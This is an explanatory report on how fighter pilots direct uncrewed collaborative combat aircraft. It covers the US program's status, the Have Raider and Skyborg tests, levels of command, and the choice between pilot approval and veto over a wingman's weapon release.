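# Fighter pilots directing collaborative combat aircraft from the cockpit

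## What a collaborative combat aircraft is and what the pilot does with it

A collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) is an uncrewed jet that flies and fights alongside crewed fighters. It carries sensors, jammers or weapons. A person, who will typically be the pilot of one of those fighters, gives it orders, and its onboard software works out the flying and tactics needed to carry them out. The US Air Force also uses the name for its program to buy these aircraft. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Air Force Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA)* (2025), the missions the Air Force has in mind for them include air-to-air combat, attacks on ground targets, electronic warfare and reconnaissance.

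The main argument for buying collaborative combat aircraft is that the Air Force needs more aircraft. In May 2026 Air Force Secretary Troy Meink told Congress that the service had 1,098 fighters, fewer than the 1,145 the law then required. The Congressional Research Service's *Air Force Fighter Force Structure* (2026) discusses this shortfall alongside plans to retire many older fighters, buy more F-35s and F-15EXs, and develop a new fighter, the F-47. In *Five Imperatives for Developing Collaborative Combat Aircraft for Teaming Operations*, the former F-16 pilot Heather Penney (2022) argued that a war with China would require an even larger force, because the distances in the Pacific keep so many aircraft in transit. Buying uncrewed jets at about a third of the price of a crewed fighter is one way to enlarge the force, and losing one does not kill a pilot.

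### Neither a remotely piloted drone nor a missile

The MQ-9 Reaper is the military drone most people have seen in pictures. A pilot and other crew on the ground, sometimes thousands of miles away, use a satellite link to fly it, operate its cameras and launch its weapons. Penney points to two drawbacks of this arrangement: it requires a great many people, and it depends on satellite communications that an enemy can attack.

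Software flies a collaborative combat aircraft (CCA). Even when the order is as small as "turn left," the software moves the control surfaces and keeps the jet clear of nearby aircraft. *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes the aim as an aircraft that flies itself and carries out strikes, reconnaissance or jamming with minimal direction from the pilots it accompanies.

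A missile also flies itself, but unlike a CCA it isn't meant to come back. Penney's history of uncrewed aircraft begins with an early forerunner of the missile, the Kettering Bug of 1918, a small biplane made mostly of wood and paper. Its operator worked out how many engine revolutions would take it to the target. After that many turns the engine stopped, the wings came off and the fuselage fell with its explosive. Modern missiles steer far better, but a person still decides to use one before its only flight. A CCA carries missiles of its own, and it may receive dozens of orders between takeoff and landing. A person may have to decide several times whether it should shoot at aircraft that nobody had detected when it took off.

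Penney defines CCAs as "semi-autonomous" aircraft that will still need human interaction to carry out a mission. The amount and kind of interaction depend on what the human is already doing.

### What a formation lead already does

Fighters seldom fight alone. The usual unit is a pair, and two pairs make a flight of four. One pilot leads, and the others, the human wingmen, keep formation, search the part of the sky the lead gives them and attack the targets the lead assigns.

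In a beyond-visual-range fight, pilots shoot from tens of kilometers away at aircraft they see as symbols on a display. An air battle manager, an officer aboard a radar aircraft or at a ground station, tells the flight lead where the unknown and hostile aircraft are, and the lead compares that description with the cockpit picture. In modern fighters, software builds much of that picture by merging data from several sensors into one position and identity for each aircraft, called a fused track. The lead then decides whether to engage and, if so, divides the opposing aircraft among the flight so that two missiles don't go to one target while another is missed.

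Someone must also confirm that each target is hostile. The rules of engagement, the orders that state when force is permitted and on what evidence, set the standard. The range at which to fire also has to be chosen, because a missile fired too early may run out of energy and one fired too late gives the opponent time to shoot first. After launch, the shooter often has to keep tracking the target and send corrections to the missile until the missile's own radar seeker can take over. Meanwhile, the lead is flying an airplane, watching fuel and remaining weapons, looking out for incoming missiles, and deciding whether to continue or turn the formation away.

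Two jets flying straight at each other, each at 950 kilometers per hour, close at 1,900. If they start 80 kilometers apart, they meet in about two and a half minutes, and only part of that time is useful for a missile shot. Real fighters turn, climb and often fly faster, so this is only a rough estimate of the time into which a pilot must fit any extra task.

Aircraft designers have long worried about pilot workload. Penney recounts that in the 1960s McDonnell's engineers gave the F-4 fighter a second cockpit because they feared that one person could not maneuver, run the radar, read the instruments and work the missile switches all at once. Better displays and more computing later let the Air Force return to a single seat in the F-15. The F-22 and F-35 also have one seat, and their automation took over much of what the second crew member used to do. Directing uncrewed aircraft now gives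 the pilot a new task.

Penney proposes that engineers study formations of piloted aircraft as a first model for how people and CCAs should work together. The Air Force already calls the CCA the "wingman" and the pilot who directs it the "quarterback." From here on, "wingman" alone means the uncrewed aircraft. A human wingman is a trained officer who looks at the same target as the lead, knows the same rules and can hold fire when something seems wrong. A CCA has no one aboard to do this, so any human judgment about its shot has to come from someone else, most likely the lead, who is already busy for the full two and a half minutes.

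### The US program in December 2026

Two designs are in production. In June 2026 the Air Force gave contracts to General Atomics for the FQ-42 and to Anduril for the FQ-44 (U.S. Air Force, *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*). The two designs make up Increment 1, the first round of purchases. Many reports call them the YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force designates two Mission Design Series for collaborative combat aircraft* explains the letters: Y marks a prototype and is dropped in production, F means fighter, Q means uncrewed, and the final A marks the first version. Despite the F, these aircraft don't count toward the minimum size of the fighter fleet set by law, which includes only aircraft with one or two people aboard.

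The program has moved quickly for combat aircraft, helped by earlier research such as the Skyborg autonomy project. The two prototypes first flew in August and October 2025. A YFQ-42A crashed shortly after takeoff in April 2026, which stopped that type's test flights for about six weeks until a software fix was ready. By September the Air Force had received a new FQ-42 at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada (Singsit, 2026, *USAF receives FQ-42 Vengeance as CCA programme advances*). According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026), each type has also launched a missile at a digital target, the YFQ-44A in July and the YFQ-42A in November, and both were due to join the Emerald Flag exercise in December.

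The planned fleet has grown. The June contracts came with a goal of more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade. In a September speech, Meink raised the goal to at least 500 in service by 2032 (Stassis, 2026, *Vengeance and Fury*). Those 500 are separate from another 500 drones the service wants to replace the MQ-9 (Trevithick, 2026, *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032*). The long-run figure is about 1,000, based on a 2023 planning assumption of two CCAs for each of roughly 500 advanced fighters. How many CCAs one pilot can direct is still unsettled. Some of the later aircraft may be new types, since up to six designs could go forward in Increment 2, whose concept phase may end by May 2027 (Novelly, 2026, *Up to six designs could move ahead*).

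The exact price of a collaborative combat aircraft is classified. Col. Timothy Helfrich, who runs the Air Force's fighter programs, told reporters that the service was meeting or beating its goal of a third of the cost of an F-35, or under about $30 million per aircraft according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. For fiscal 2027, according to Army Recognition, the Air Force has requested $1.431 billion for development, up from $891 million enacted for 2026. It has also requested $996.5 million to begin buying aircraft and $150 million for advance procurement, for a total of nearly $2.6 billion.

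Pilots of the F-22, a single-seat stealth fighter, are to be the first to direct CCAs from the air. The US Air Force's 2026 budget request included 142 cockpit tablets for this purpose, or about one for every combat-ready F-22, according to the calculation in TWZ's *F-22 Raptors Will Be First To Control ‘Fighter Drone’ Collaborative Combat Aircraft*. The F-35 and the future F-47 are to follow. In early October 2026, an F-22 pilot directed a YFQ-44A in flight for the first time, as D'Urso (2026) describes in *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*.

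### Pilot, mission autonomy and datalink

On that October flight, the pilot gave what Stassis (2026), in *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*, calls high-level directives. Software aboard the single YFQ-44A interpreted them and carried them out in a simulated mission, according to the Air Force statement relayed by 曾 (2026), in *首次！座艙中直接下達指令 美F-22空中即時指揮YFQ-44A*. Any such order involves the pilot, the wingman's mission autonomy and the datalink between them.

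Mission autonomy is the software that turns an order into tactics. At a conference in February 2026, Helfrich distinguished it from flight autonomy, the safety-critical software that keeps the aircraft in the air (Cantwell, 2026, *An Inside Look at the Air Force's Robot Wingmen*). The Air Force buys mission autonomy separately from the airframe. Six companies may compete to supply it, and three of them (Anduril, RTX Collins Aerospace and Shield AI) have funded work under way. The service plans to pick a main supplier for Increment 1 by summer 2027. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* describes a government-owned standard that is supposed to let the same software run on different aircraft.

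This is convenient for engineers, but it means the pilot could have two wingmen that look identical on the ramp and respond differently to the same order because they carry different software. Lt. Col. Matthew Jensen, who commands the unit that experiments with CCAs, told the same conference that he hopes to fly, criticize the software and have an improved version the next day. That would be a good way to fix faults, but a pilot's sense of what a wingman will do, acquired over many practice flights, could go out of date overnight.

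The datalink is the radio connection that carries the pilot's orders to the wingman and sends back the wingman's position, condition and sensor tracks. When the fighter's own sensors cannot detect the wingman's target and no other aircraft is reporting it, everything the pilot knows about it comes through this link. The link can be slow, and an enemy can jam it.

### Approving a shot and vetoing one

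Suppose the wingman's software has classified a distant aircraft as hostile and the target is within missile range. There are two basic ways to give the pilot control over the shot. Under an approval rule, the wingman can't fire until the pilot gives release consent, which is a human's permission to fire a particular weapon. Engineers and lawyers often call this having a human "in the loop." Under a veto rule, the wingman notifies the pilot that it is about to fire, then fires unless the pilot stops it. This is usually called having a human "on the loop."

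The choice between approval and veto is largely a choice about which mistake to risk when the wingman gets no answer. The two rules might produce exactly the same shots when the pilot has time to respond. But a pilot might spend fifteen seconds turning hard to escape an incoming missile and never glance at the wingman's display. If the wingman needs approval to fire, it may lose the chance to shoot, and the hostile aircraft may go on to kill someone. Under the veto rule, it fires at a target that no human has looked at. A jammed datalink has the same effect as a busy pilot, unless the designers have added a rule that forbids firing without a working connection.

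Approvals also differ in how much they cover. A pilot may approve one missile at one aircraft, or tell the wingman to attack a target and let software decide the number and timing of shots. An order to defend an area could include standing permission to fire at anything hostile that enters it. A human would then have authorized the shot before any radar detected the target, perhaps ten minutes earlier.

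An approval rule doesn't guarantee that anyone has thought about the shot either, since a pilot who automatically approves every request adds about as much judgment as one who never uses a veto. People who work with a usually reliable machine tend to accept its recommendations without checking them enough, which psychologists call automation bias.

On December 1, 2026, Lt. Gen. Luke Cropsey, a senior Air Force acquisition official, described "a massive cognitive load that is literally overwhelming the ability of our operators," as Trevithick (2026) reported in *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones*. Cropsey wanted to make the choice of where to point and what to shoot largely intuitive for the person in the fight. In *Air Force Puts Afterburners on Drone Wingman Development*, Seck (2026) quotes Helfrich recalling that pilots first wanted every detail of what a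 CCA was doing, then decided they could do without much of it as they grew comfortable. This is an official's recollection about his own program, without measurements. The pilots may have learned which details do not matter, but they may also have stopped looking at some that would one day have given them reason not to fire.

A simple screen lets a pilot consent quickly, with or without good grounds. What must the pilot know about an uncrewed wingman's target, and what must the pilot have time to do with that knowledge, for the authorization to be a real decision?

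## Have Raider and Skyborg: the first US tests of autonomous wingmen

About a decade before it ordered the FQ-42 and FQ-44, the Air Force began testing how a fighter pilot and an uncrewed wingman might divide the work. The Air Force Research Laboratory's Loyal Wingman project called for an aircraft that could handle all its basic flying "without full-time direction from the manned lead," as quoted in Fortune's *Autonomous fighter jets join the F-35* (2016). The Air Force already had uncrewed F-16s, but people flew them by remote control as practice targets. A fighter pilot who had to control a wingman that way would be flying two airplanes at once.

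### Have Raider I

Skunk Works, Lockheed Martin's advanced development division, tested an autonomous wingman in 2015 in a series of flights called Have Raider I. VISTA, a modified F-16, stood in for the uncrewed aircraft. The Air Force Test Pilot School has used VISTA since 2001 to show students how differently aircraft can handle. Engineers can also use it to fly software they don't yet trust. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Modified NF-16 helps accelerate tactical autonomy development*, a safety pilot on board can always turn off the software under test, and a separate system disengages it automatically if the aircraft crosses preset limits.

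An ordinary F-16 with its own pilot flew as the lead. According to Lockheed Martin (2017), VISTA flew in formation with the lead, left to carry out a ground attack, and rejoined when the attack was over. Software flew VISTA, and an automatic collision-avoidance system helped keep the two jets apart.

Warwick's *Lockheed’s Skunk Works Demos Autonomy For Unmanned Loyal Wingman* describes several ways the lead pilot could give orders. One was to control VISTA directly through the F-16's upfront controls, a panel of buttons in front of the pilot. Another was to select a preplanned mission, which VISTA would fly, checking the damage to the target before returning to the formation.

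The team also tried an order that needed no radio. Human pilots keeping radio silence sometimes signal with a wing flash, rolling the airplane 90 degrees and back, to tell the others to change position. Shawn Whitcomb, who managed Lockheed Martin's Loyal Wingman work, told Warwick that the engineers programmed VISTA to respond to this maneuver according to the phase of the mission. At one point, for example, a wing flash would move VISTA from abreast of the lead to closer in, behind and to the side. An enemy can't jam a wing flash, but the mission phase in the software has to match the one the pilot has in mind. A pilot in a fight also rolls the airplane for many other reasons, so a signal like this probably suits the quieter parts of a flight.

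Before takeoff in Have Raider I, planners prepared the missions and programmers decided what a wing flash would mean. In the air, the lead pilot chose which mission to start and when. That division of work could be reasonable for an attack on a fixed ground target, because people can study the target beforehand and the pilot's order starts a plan they have already thought through. Nobody can study a hostile aircraft this way before a sensor has found it.

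### Have Raider II

The second series ran for two weeks in March 2017 at Edwards Air Force Base in California. VISTA flew again, but a "virtual" lead on the ground replaced the lead aircraft and sent commands over a datalink.

This time the software had to make the plan. The operator set priorities, and the software planned a ground attack by several participants, including VISTA, ranking tasks by those priorities and the aircraft and weapons available. During the flight, the testers sent VISTA a report that the lead had detected a simulated surface-to-air missile site that the plan hadn't allowed for. The software found a new route that kept VISTA away from the missiles and still let it make its attack. The testers then added more missile sites and targets. They also cut the datalink to see whether VISTA would carry on with the plan and rejoin the network once the link came back, and they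 looked at how the software would rearrange the mission after losing a type of weapon.

Smithsonian magazine's *Military Drones Can Now Deal With Threats on Their Own* presents these flights as proof that a drone can detect and respond to unexpected threats without human help. But in the magazine's example, a message alerted VISTA to the missile site, so the software didn't have to find the site with a sensor or check whether the report was true. The example is good evidence about replanning but very little evidence about identifying targets, which matters most when a pilot has to approve a shot.

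The Test Pilot School's students, who were already experienced pilots, later flew the same missions without knowing which threats would appear or how the software had dealt with them. The comparison was sensible, but the formal evaluation was still under way when Whitcomb discussed it with Smithsonian magazine, and he gave no scores. He said that the computer could follow the procedures perfectly and so carry out the mission's intent "to the letter." Whitcomb managed the project, so his claim calls for some caution. Following procedures also doesn't cover everything a wingman does. A commander who sets priorities before a mission can't foresee everything, and part of what a human wingman contributes is noticing when the instructions no longer fit what is happening.

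Lockheed Martin's engineers put the planning software on an extra processor and connected it to VISTA's flight control computer through a gateway. They followed an Air Force standard called Open Mission Systems, which let them quickly add components from different suppliers. Today's collaborative combat aircraft separate mission autonomy from flight autonomy in much the same way.

In 2015, the pilot who led from the air used direct control, prepared missions and simple signals. In 2017, when the software made its own plans, the lead was on the ground and had no airplane to fly. Lockheed Martin's *Unmanned Military Case Study-Have Raider Demo* presents formation flying and replanning as tasks of a single experiment, so a reader could easily think a pilot in a fighter directed both. The company also says this kind of teaming reduces a pilot's mental workload. That may be right, but Have Raider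 II could not show it. The Skunk Works had only begun to evaluate pilot vehicle interfaces (the screens, controls and software through which a pilot would direct a wingman), with ideas ranging from touchscreens to voice recognition.

### Skyborg and its portable software

In 2019 the Air Force made Skyborg one of its first three Vanguards, research programs with priority for money and attention. Have Raider's software had run on one unusual F-16, but Skyborg's engineers wanted software they could move between many kinds of inexpensive drone.

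The Air Force called Skyborg's software the autonomy core system, and officials often called it a brain. The government owned it, and its modular design let engineers add or combine applications for different missions. Aircraft companies would not have to develop their own autonomy software, and the Air Force would not have to start again with each new aircraft. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Skyborg program seeks industry input for artificial intelligence initiative* describes Skyborg as "a vessel for AI technologies," from simple algorithms that fly the aircraft to more complicated ones that perform parts of a mission. The laboratory said it was building on earlier work that included Have Raider and software that automatically keeps aircraft from hitting the ground or each other.

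The Air Force said its future wingmen might fly ahead of crewed fighters to extend the reach of their sensors, draw enemy missiles away from them, and fire at targets the pilots had designated, according to Davis, in *Skyborg*. People would remain responsible for every lethal decision. Will Roper, then the head of Air Force acquisition, was enthusiastic but warned that existing artificial intelligence was fragile. He said an opponent on the battlefield would be trying to confuse it, and "it's very easy to do."

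### The XQ-58A, the F-22 and the F-35

Another part of the plan ran into trouble before the core system had flown. The F-22 and F-35 use different stealthy datalinks and cannot read each other's messages. On December 9, 2020, at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona, the Air Force tried to solve this with an XQ-58A Valkyrie, a small Kratos jet drone that takes off with the help of rockets. The Valkyrie carried a translator called gatewayONE and was meant to fly near the fighters, receive data from one type and pass it to the other.

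The Valkyrie's communications equipment lost its connection shortly after takeoff. Roper told reporters that a connector had probably come loose during the rocket launch, since the gateway itself was fine when the drone landed (C4ISRNET, *Here's why the Valkyrie drone couldn't translate between an F-35 and F-22*, 2020). The test met nine of its 18 objectives.

A second gateway on the ground saved much of the day's testing. Through it, an F-35A passed a target cue to an F-22, and ground operators sent both fighters tracks that appeared on the pilots' normal displays, according to the U.S. Air Force's *gatewayONE and attritableONE test moves joint force one step closer to “IoT.mil”* (2020). The equipment on the ground connected the fighters, although Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Wildly Successful’ Skyborg Will Become Program of Record* later credited the drone.

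The Valkyrie did fly semi-autonomously beside the two stealth fighters for the first time. DSIAC's *Successful attritableONE (XQ-58 Valkyrie) Return to Flight Test Enables Formation Flight* (2020) reports that the F-22 and F-35 formed up on the drone, which kept flying its own course. This was the reverse of what a flight lead would expect, since the human pilots had to hold position. A remote operator at Yuma, not the fighter pilots, controlled the drone, according to an Air Force photo caption reproduced in The Dead District's *gatewayONE and attritableONE test moves* (2020).

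The failure was an ordinary hardware fault that better assembly might well prevent. But it happened without any enemy jamming, and although the drone kept flying, the fighters lost everything it was there to relay. A pilot who depends on a wingman's sensors could face the same situation, with the drone flying normally in the right place but sending no information.

### What Skyborg flew in 2021

The autonomy core system first flew on April 29, 2021, aboard a Kratos UTAP-22, a jet derived from a target drone. The flight from Tyndall Air Force Base in Florida lasted two hours and ten minutes and was the first of three the team completed by May 5, according to Scott (2021).

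The software performed what the Air Force Research Laboratory called foundational behaviors. It flew the aircraft, obeyed navigation commands and made coordinated maneuvers. It also stayed within the aircraft's flight envelope, the range of conditions in which the jet can fly safely, and reacted to geo-fences. These are virtual boundaries that the software has to change course to stay inside, as The War Zone's *First Test Flight Of Skyborg's "Computer Brain" Flown On UTAP-22* explains. These behaviors were a reasonable place to begin, because a wingman that strays out of its airspace endangers everyone else in the formation.

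On June 24, less than two months after the UTAP-22 tests, the team flew the same software release on a considerably different aircraft, the General Atomics MQ-20 Avenger, during a large exercise at Edwards. A remote safety pilot first brought the Avenger to steady, level flight, and then an operator handed control to the software. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Skyborg Successfully Integrates into Orange Flag Large Force Test Event* reports that the Avenger went through the same basic behaviors during the flight, which lasted two and a half hours.

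Two Avengers flew together on October 26, exchanging messages to coordinate. They too followed navigation commands and stayed inside their geo-fences while people watched from a ground control station, according to Edwards AFB's *Skyborg Demonstrates Unmanned-Unmanned Autonomous Teaming at Orange Flag*.

The Air Force did not report a fighter pilot giving orders in any of these flights. In April there was an airborne control station as well as one on the ground, but the laboratory described both as monitoring the drone. After each of the three events, it listed direct teaming with crewed aircraft as something for the future. (General Atomics did have a person aboard a propeller plane command an Avenger from a tablet that August, but its announcement made no mention of Skyborg.)

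Later flights are harder to judge. Two Valkyries flew a series of Skyborg tests in mid-2022. Jeffrey Herro, a Kratos executive, told reporters that these tests differed from earlier ones but wouldn't explain how, according to Defense News' *Valkyrie success may push Skyborg drone concept to other programs* (2022). A fighter pilot may have directed a drone in one of these tests.

### What passed into the CCA program

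Brig. Gen. Dale White, who oversaw the Air Force's fighter programs at the time, considered the move from one manufacturer's aircraft to another's Skyborg's most important result. He concluded from it that autonomy was mature enough for a purchasing program, and he said that the CCA effort would not be "starting from zero." The Air Force asked for more than $100 million over two years to develop the technology further. In 2022 Kristen Baldwin, a senior Air Force science official, said that all of Skyborg's technology, including its software architecture, would go to the new program after a final demonstration in 2023 (DefenseScoop, *AFRL’s Skyborg program gearing up for final software demonstration*).

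The Air Force's separate purchases of airframes and mission autonomy reflect this earlier work. Cantwell reported in 2026 that General Atomics was flying its prototype with software from Collins Aerospace, while Anduril was using Shield AI's. Helfrich said the laboratory's work since Skyborg helped the first CCAs fly so soon after the contracts.

The 2021 flights showed only that software for basic flying could move between two airframes, a narrower conclusion than White's. Air combat tactics depend far more on the particular jet, including how tightly it turns, what its sensors can detect and which missiles it carries. When Skyborg was about to become part of a larger program, Caitlin Lee of the Mitchell Institute, an aerospace research group, said developers would have to keep integrating and optimizing the software for each aircraft.

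Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall was by then talking about four or five drones for each crewed fighter. The largest Skyborg formation the Air Force had described was two drones with no fighter. The service had not reported firing a weapon in any Have Raider or Skyborg flight, so a wingman shooting at a target chosen by a pilot was still only an idea. The software also had not been tested against the kind of opponent that worried Roper. In Have Raider II, the testers chose where the missile sites appeared, and deliberately cutting a datalink imitates only one thing an enemy might do.

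None of these tests put much pressure on a pilot, either. The lead in Have Raider I was flying an airplane, but Lockheed Martin published no measurements of how much attention VISTA took, and nobody directed a wingman from a fighter cockpit in the later flights that the Air Force described. By July 2025, however, the pilots of an F-16C and an F-15E had each controlled two Valkyries in an air combat training scenario, according to *Air Force advances human-machine teaming with autonomous collaborative platforms* (Hodges, 2025).

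## How a pilot's order becomes a wingman's action

A fighter pilot's order passes through two radios and several computer programs, often from different companies, before the wingman acts on it. How much those programs must work out depends on the order, and ranges from almost nothing to most of an attack.

### From the pilot's hand to the control surfaces

To have a wingman intercept an aircraft, the pilot selects the wingman, the task and the aircraft's fused track on the pilot vehicle interface. The interface software packs those choices into a message, which the fighter's radio sends. On a flight in October 2025, orders from an F-22 went from a tablet to the fighter's GRACE module, and then through a pair of L3Harris radios to an MQ-20 Avenger, according to General Atomics' *GA-ASI Lockheed Martin and L3Harris Collaborate on Crewed-Uncrewed Teaming Flight Test* (2025).

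The software at both ends has to interpret the message the same way. The Air Force has a government-owned catalog of messages for this purpose, set out in Open Arsenal's *Universal Command and Control (C2) Interface (UCI) Standard* (2026). The standard covers orders and situation reports and specifies the pattern in which systems exchange them, but it leaves the encoding and the radio link to each program. Programs can also adopt only the messages they need, so two aircraft could both follow the standard while one lacks a message the other can send. Engineers can fix such a mismatch before takeoff. But matching messages only ensure that both aircraft understand "intercept" as the same order, and there are many ways to fly an intercept.

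Aboard the wingman, the mission autonomy combines the order with data it already has, such as the wingman's position and the tracks of other aircraft. It then works out a course and sends instructions to the flight autonomy, which moves the control surfaces. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCA's AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight* explains that even a takeoff works this way, with a person giving the basic direction and the mission autonomy then directing the flight software.

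The wingman then reports whether it has accepted the order, and later how the task is going. Some figures on this exchange come from Autonomy for Air Combat Missions, a Pentagon-sponsored project that included the Air Force Research Laboratory. Nine former military pilots each flew four simulated fights. In each fight, the pilot flew a fighter with three wingmen and had ten minutes to destroy four enemy aircraft before a friendly bomber arrived. To give an order, the pilot called the wingman with a control on the joystick, spoke into a headset, and confirmed with the joystick.

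In *Human Performance Modeling*, a thesis at the Air Force Institute of Technology, Andrews (2020) counted the orders in the video recordings. The wingmen accepted 527 orders and declined 12. The pilots repeated 64, or about one in eight. A repeat could mean a misheard word or an impatient pilot. *Reshaping Airpower* (Andrews, Rusnock and colleagues, 2020) notes that these pilots were not experts in the virtual cockpit. Practice might reduce the number of repeats, but in a fight that lasts two or three minutes, repeating one order in eight is a real drawback.

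An acceptance confirms only that the software has an order it can carry out, so the pilot still doesn't know how the wingman will do it.

### Three levels of command

Andrews sorted the orders into three levels, according to how much each one left to the wingman.

The lowest level is vector steering. The pilot gives a heading, height or speed, such as "turn left 45 degrees," and the software flies it. The pilot can predict the wingman's path almost completely, except when the flight software swerves to avoid a collision. However, the order doesn't change with the situation. If the aircraft the pilot had in mind turns away, the wingman continues on its old heading until somebody gives it a new one.

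In a pilot-directed engagement, the pilot names a goal and the software decides how to fly the wingman to achieve it. Andrews's examples are to "form up" on another wingman and to "intercept target 1." Despite the word "engagement," neither order includes an attack. The pilot still chooses the target and knows roughly where the wingman will end up, but doesn't know which side it will approach from or at what altitude. Not knowing the route could matter a great deal to a pilot about to fly through the same airspace.

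The highest level is the tactical battle manager. The pilot tells one wingman, or a group of them, to "attack target 1." The software decides how to do it and begins without asking for approval, although the pilot can still veto its next action. Whether such an order should also count as consent to release weapons is a separate question. DARPA's *Air Combat Evolution* describes a similar division of labor in a research program on autonomous dogfighting, where the machine handles the details of maneuver and engagement tactics. Some of those details, such as when to turn away from an enemy's missile, may determine whether the wingman survives.

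The name comes from software that the Naval Research Laboratory developed as part of the same project. Air combat experts gave it a library of outline plans, such as flying a certain heading, then flying at the target, then firing. The software fills in the numbers, runs a quick simulation of each version and picks the one that best fits its current goal. The simulations depend on what the opponents will do next, which the software infers from their heading, speed and altitude. If it infers wrongly, it may choose a bad plan because the plan did well in simulation.

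An order from a human changes the software's goal immediately, but the software can also change the goal itself, such as when a missile approaches or an opponent is exposed. David Aha, who headed the group responsible, said the software can select goals "that are not pre-programmed" (quoted in Parry, 2017, *NRL's UAV 'Wingman' Technology Used in Air Combat Trials*). This is useful when the pilot is too busy to answer, but a pilot who orders an attack on one target can't be sure the wingman will still be pursuing it a minute later. Parry reports that expert pilots in early simulations had a positive attitude toward trusting the software, but that doesn't mean they could predict what it would do.

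The time distributions that Andrews fitted to the recordings imply that a wingman took about 100 seconds on average to carry out an attack order, compared with two or three seconds for a steering order. An attack order therefore commits the pilot to a much longer stretch of behavior that someone else has designed.

The pilots in the simulator used all three levels. Of their 535 orders, 249 were to attack, 100 were at the middle level and 186 were for steering. They gave about 15 orders in each fight, or one every 35 seconds. About a third of the orders were for steering, even though the pilots could have just ordered an attack. They may have been positioning the wingmen before the fight began, or they may have wanted to control them more closely.

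Human pilots also give each other very short orders, which work because the recipient fills in the rest. Ray O'Mara, a former F-15 pilot now at the Mitchell Institute, gives the example of an order to rejoin at a certain point, which also implies that the pilots will start their airplanes, taxi, take off and not crash. A machine's ability to adapt "has to be built in," O'Mara says in the Mitchell Institute's *CCA and Pilots*. Shield AI (2026) advertises that its Hivemind software "understands commander intent." Some of that intent can go into the software before takeoff, as priorities and limits, but the software has no access to an intention that the pilot forms during the flight and doesn't communicate.

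### Two wingmen and two unknown aircraft

In a hypothetical patrol, two wingmen are flying ahead of a fighter when two unknown aircraft appear 80 kilometers away, heading toward them. The pilot wants each wingman to meet one of the aircraft and to attack if both prove hostile.

In a simplified count, someone must make seven decisions for each wingman: its heading, height and speed, two course corrections as its target maneuvers, when it fires, and when it turns away. For two wingmen, that makes 14 decisions, and choosing which wingman takes which aircraft brings the total to 15. A real engagement would involve many more, including how to use the radar and how many missiles to fire.

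| Level of command | What the pilot orders | Orders | Decisions handed over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector steering | Every heading, height, speed and correction, and when to fire and turn away | 14 | 0 of 15 |
| Pilot-directed engagement | Which aircraft each wingman intercepts, when it fires and when it turns away | 6 | 10 of 15 |
| Tactical battle manager | "Attack both aircraft," addressed to the pair | 1 | 15 of 15 |

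Andrews built a computer model of the pilot's tasks that allots 40 seconds for ordering one wingman to act by vector steering, 10 seconds by pilot-directed engagement and 5 seconds through the tactical battle manager. With two wingmen, vector steering would take the pilot 80 seconds, more than half of the roughly two and a half minutes before the jets meet. The intercept orders used in pilot-directed engagement would take about 20 seconds, and the single attack order used with the tactical battle manager would take about 5.

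In the model, the simulated pilot also did better by leaving more decisions to the wingmen's software. Of four enemy aircraft, an average of about 2.5 survived when the pilot used only steering orders, and about 1.4 when the pilot used only attack orders. Andrews says this was to be expected if the software is nearly as good as a pilot at directing the wingmen. The result doesn't show that the software is that good, and the Air Force would need to find out whether it is.

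None of the 15 decisions is about whether the two aircraft are hostile. In a pilot-directed engagement, which takes six orders, the pilot can send the wingmen toward the aircraft while still trying to identify them. The order to fire comes later, when the wingmen's sensors are closer. With the single attack order, the pilot has to be sure both aircraft are hostile before the wingmen leave their patrol, or let the software identify them. Eliminating five orders also removes several chances for the pilot to reconsider.

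The pilot could combine the levels by giving two orders to intercept and then one to attack. This takes three orders instead of 14 and keeps the attack as a separate decision, made when the pilot knows more. It seems better than the single order, provided the pilot has time to check the display again before ordering the attack.

Lockheed Martin and the University of Iowa have flown something close to this example. Aviation News' *Skunk Works® Demonstrates Airborne Battle Management of AI-Controlled Aircraft* describes how a battle manager aboard an L-39 jet used a touchscreen to assign targets to two AI-controlled L-29 jets. The L-29s then worked together to defeat two mock enemy jets with simulated weapons. The software sent its commands directly to the autopilots, according to Defense Advancement's *Airborne Battle Management Demonstrated with AI-Controlled Aircraft*. However, the person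 giving the orders was there to manage the battle, and the opposing jets were designated as enemies from the start.

### Why the Air Force buys the software separately

The Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA) is the government-owned standard for connecting mission autonomy to the aircraft. *Air Dominance Architectures* (U.S. Air Force, 2025) describes an arrangement in which the company that builds the aircraft also supplies its flight autonomy, and A-GRA defines how another company's mission autonomy connects to it. This prevents any company from keeping others out by making its connections secret.

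One reason to separate the mission software from the aircraft is money. If the aircraft's manufacturer also controlled its tactics, the Air Force would have to go back to that company for every improvement, with little choice about the price. Another is speed. Engineers can change the mission software without affecting the aircraft's airworthiness, according to the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Air Force accelerates warfighter tech, releases foundational open architectures*. But airworthiness concerns only whether the aircraft is safe to fly, so an update could leave the jet airworthy and still make it worse at choosing when to attack.

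Developers often use the word "skill" for a piece of software that performs one kind of behavior, such as flying a patrol or intercepting an aircraft. The group that developed A-GRA also produced a kit for writing software with specific behaviors, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Air Force Validates Software Architecture for Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program*. Michael Atwood, a General Atomics executive quoted by Defense Advancement, said that one of the company's test flights had combined Air Force and Navy skills in a single autonomy system.

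The buttons a pilot presses probably trigger skills. In a February 2026 flight, an F-22 pilot could order an MQ-20 to maneuver, change waypoints, fly a combat air patrol or engage an airborne threat, according to General Atomics' *GA-ASI and USAF Demonstrate Manned-Unmanned Teaming With F-22 and MQ-20* (2026). If a developer rewrites the skill for engaging a threat, the button can produce a different attack even though its label hasn't changed.

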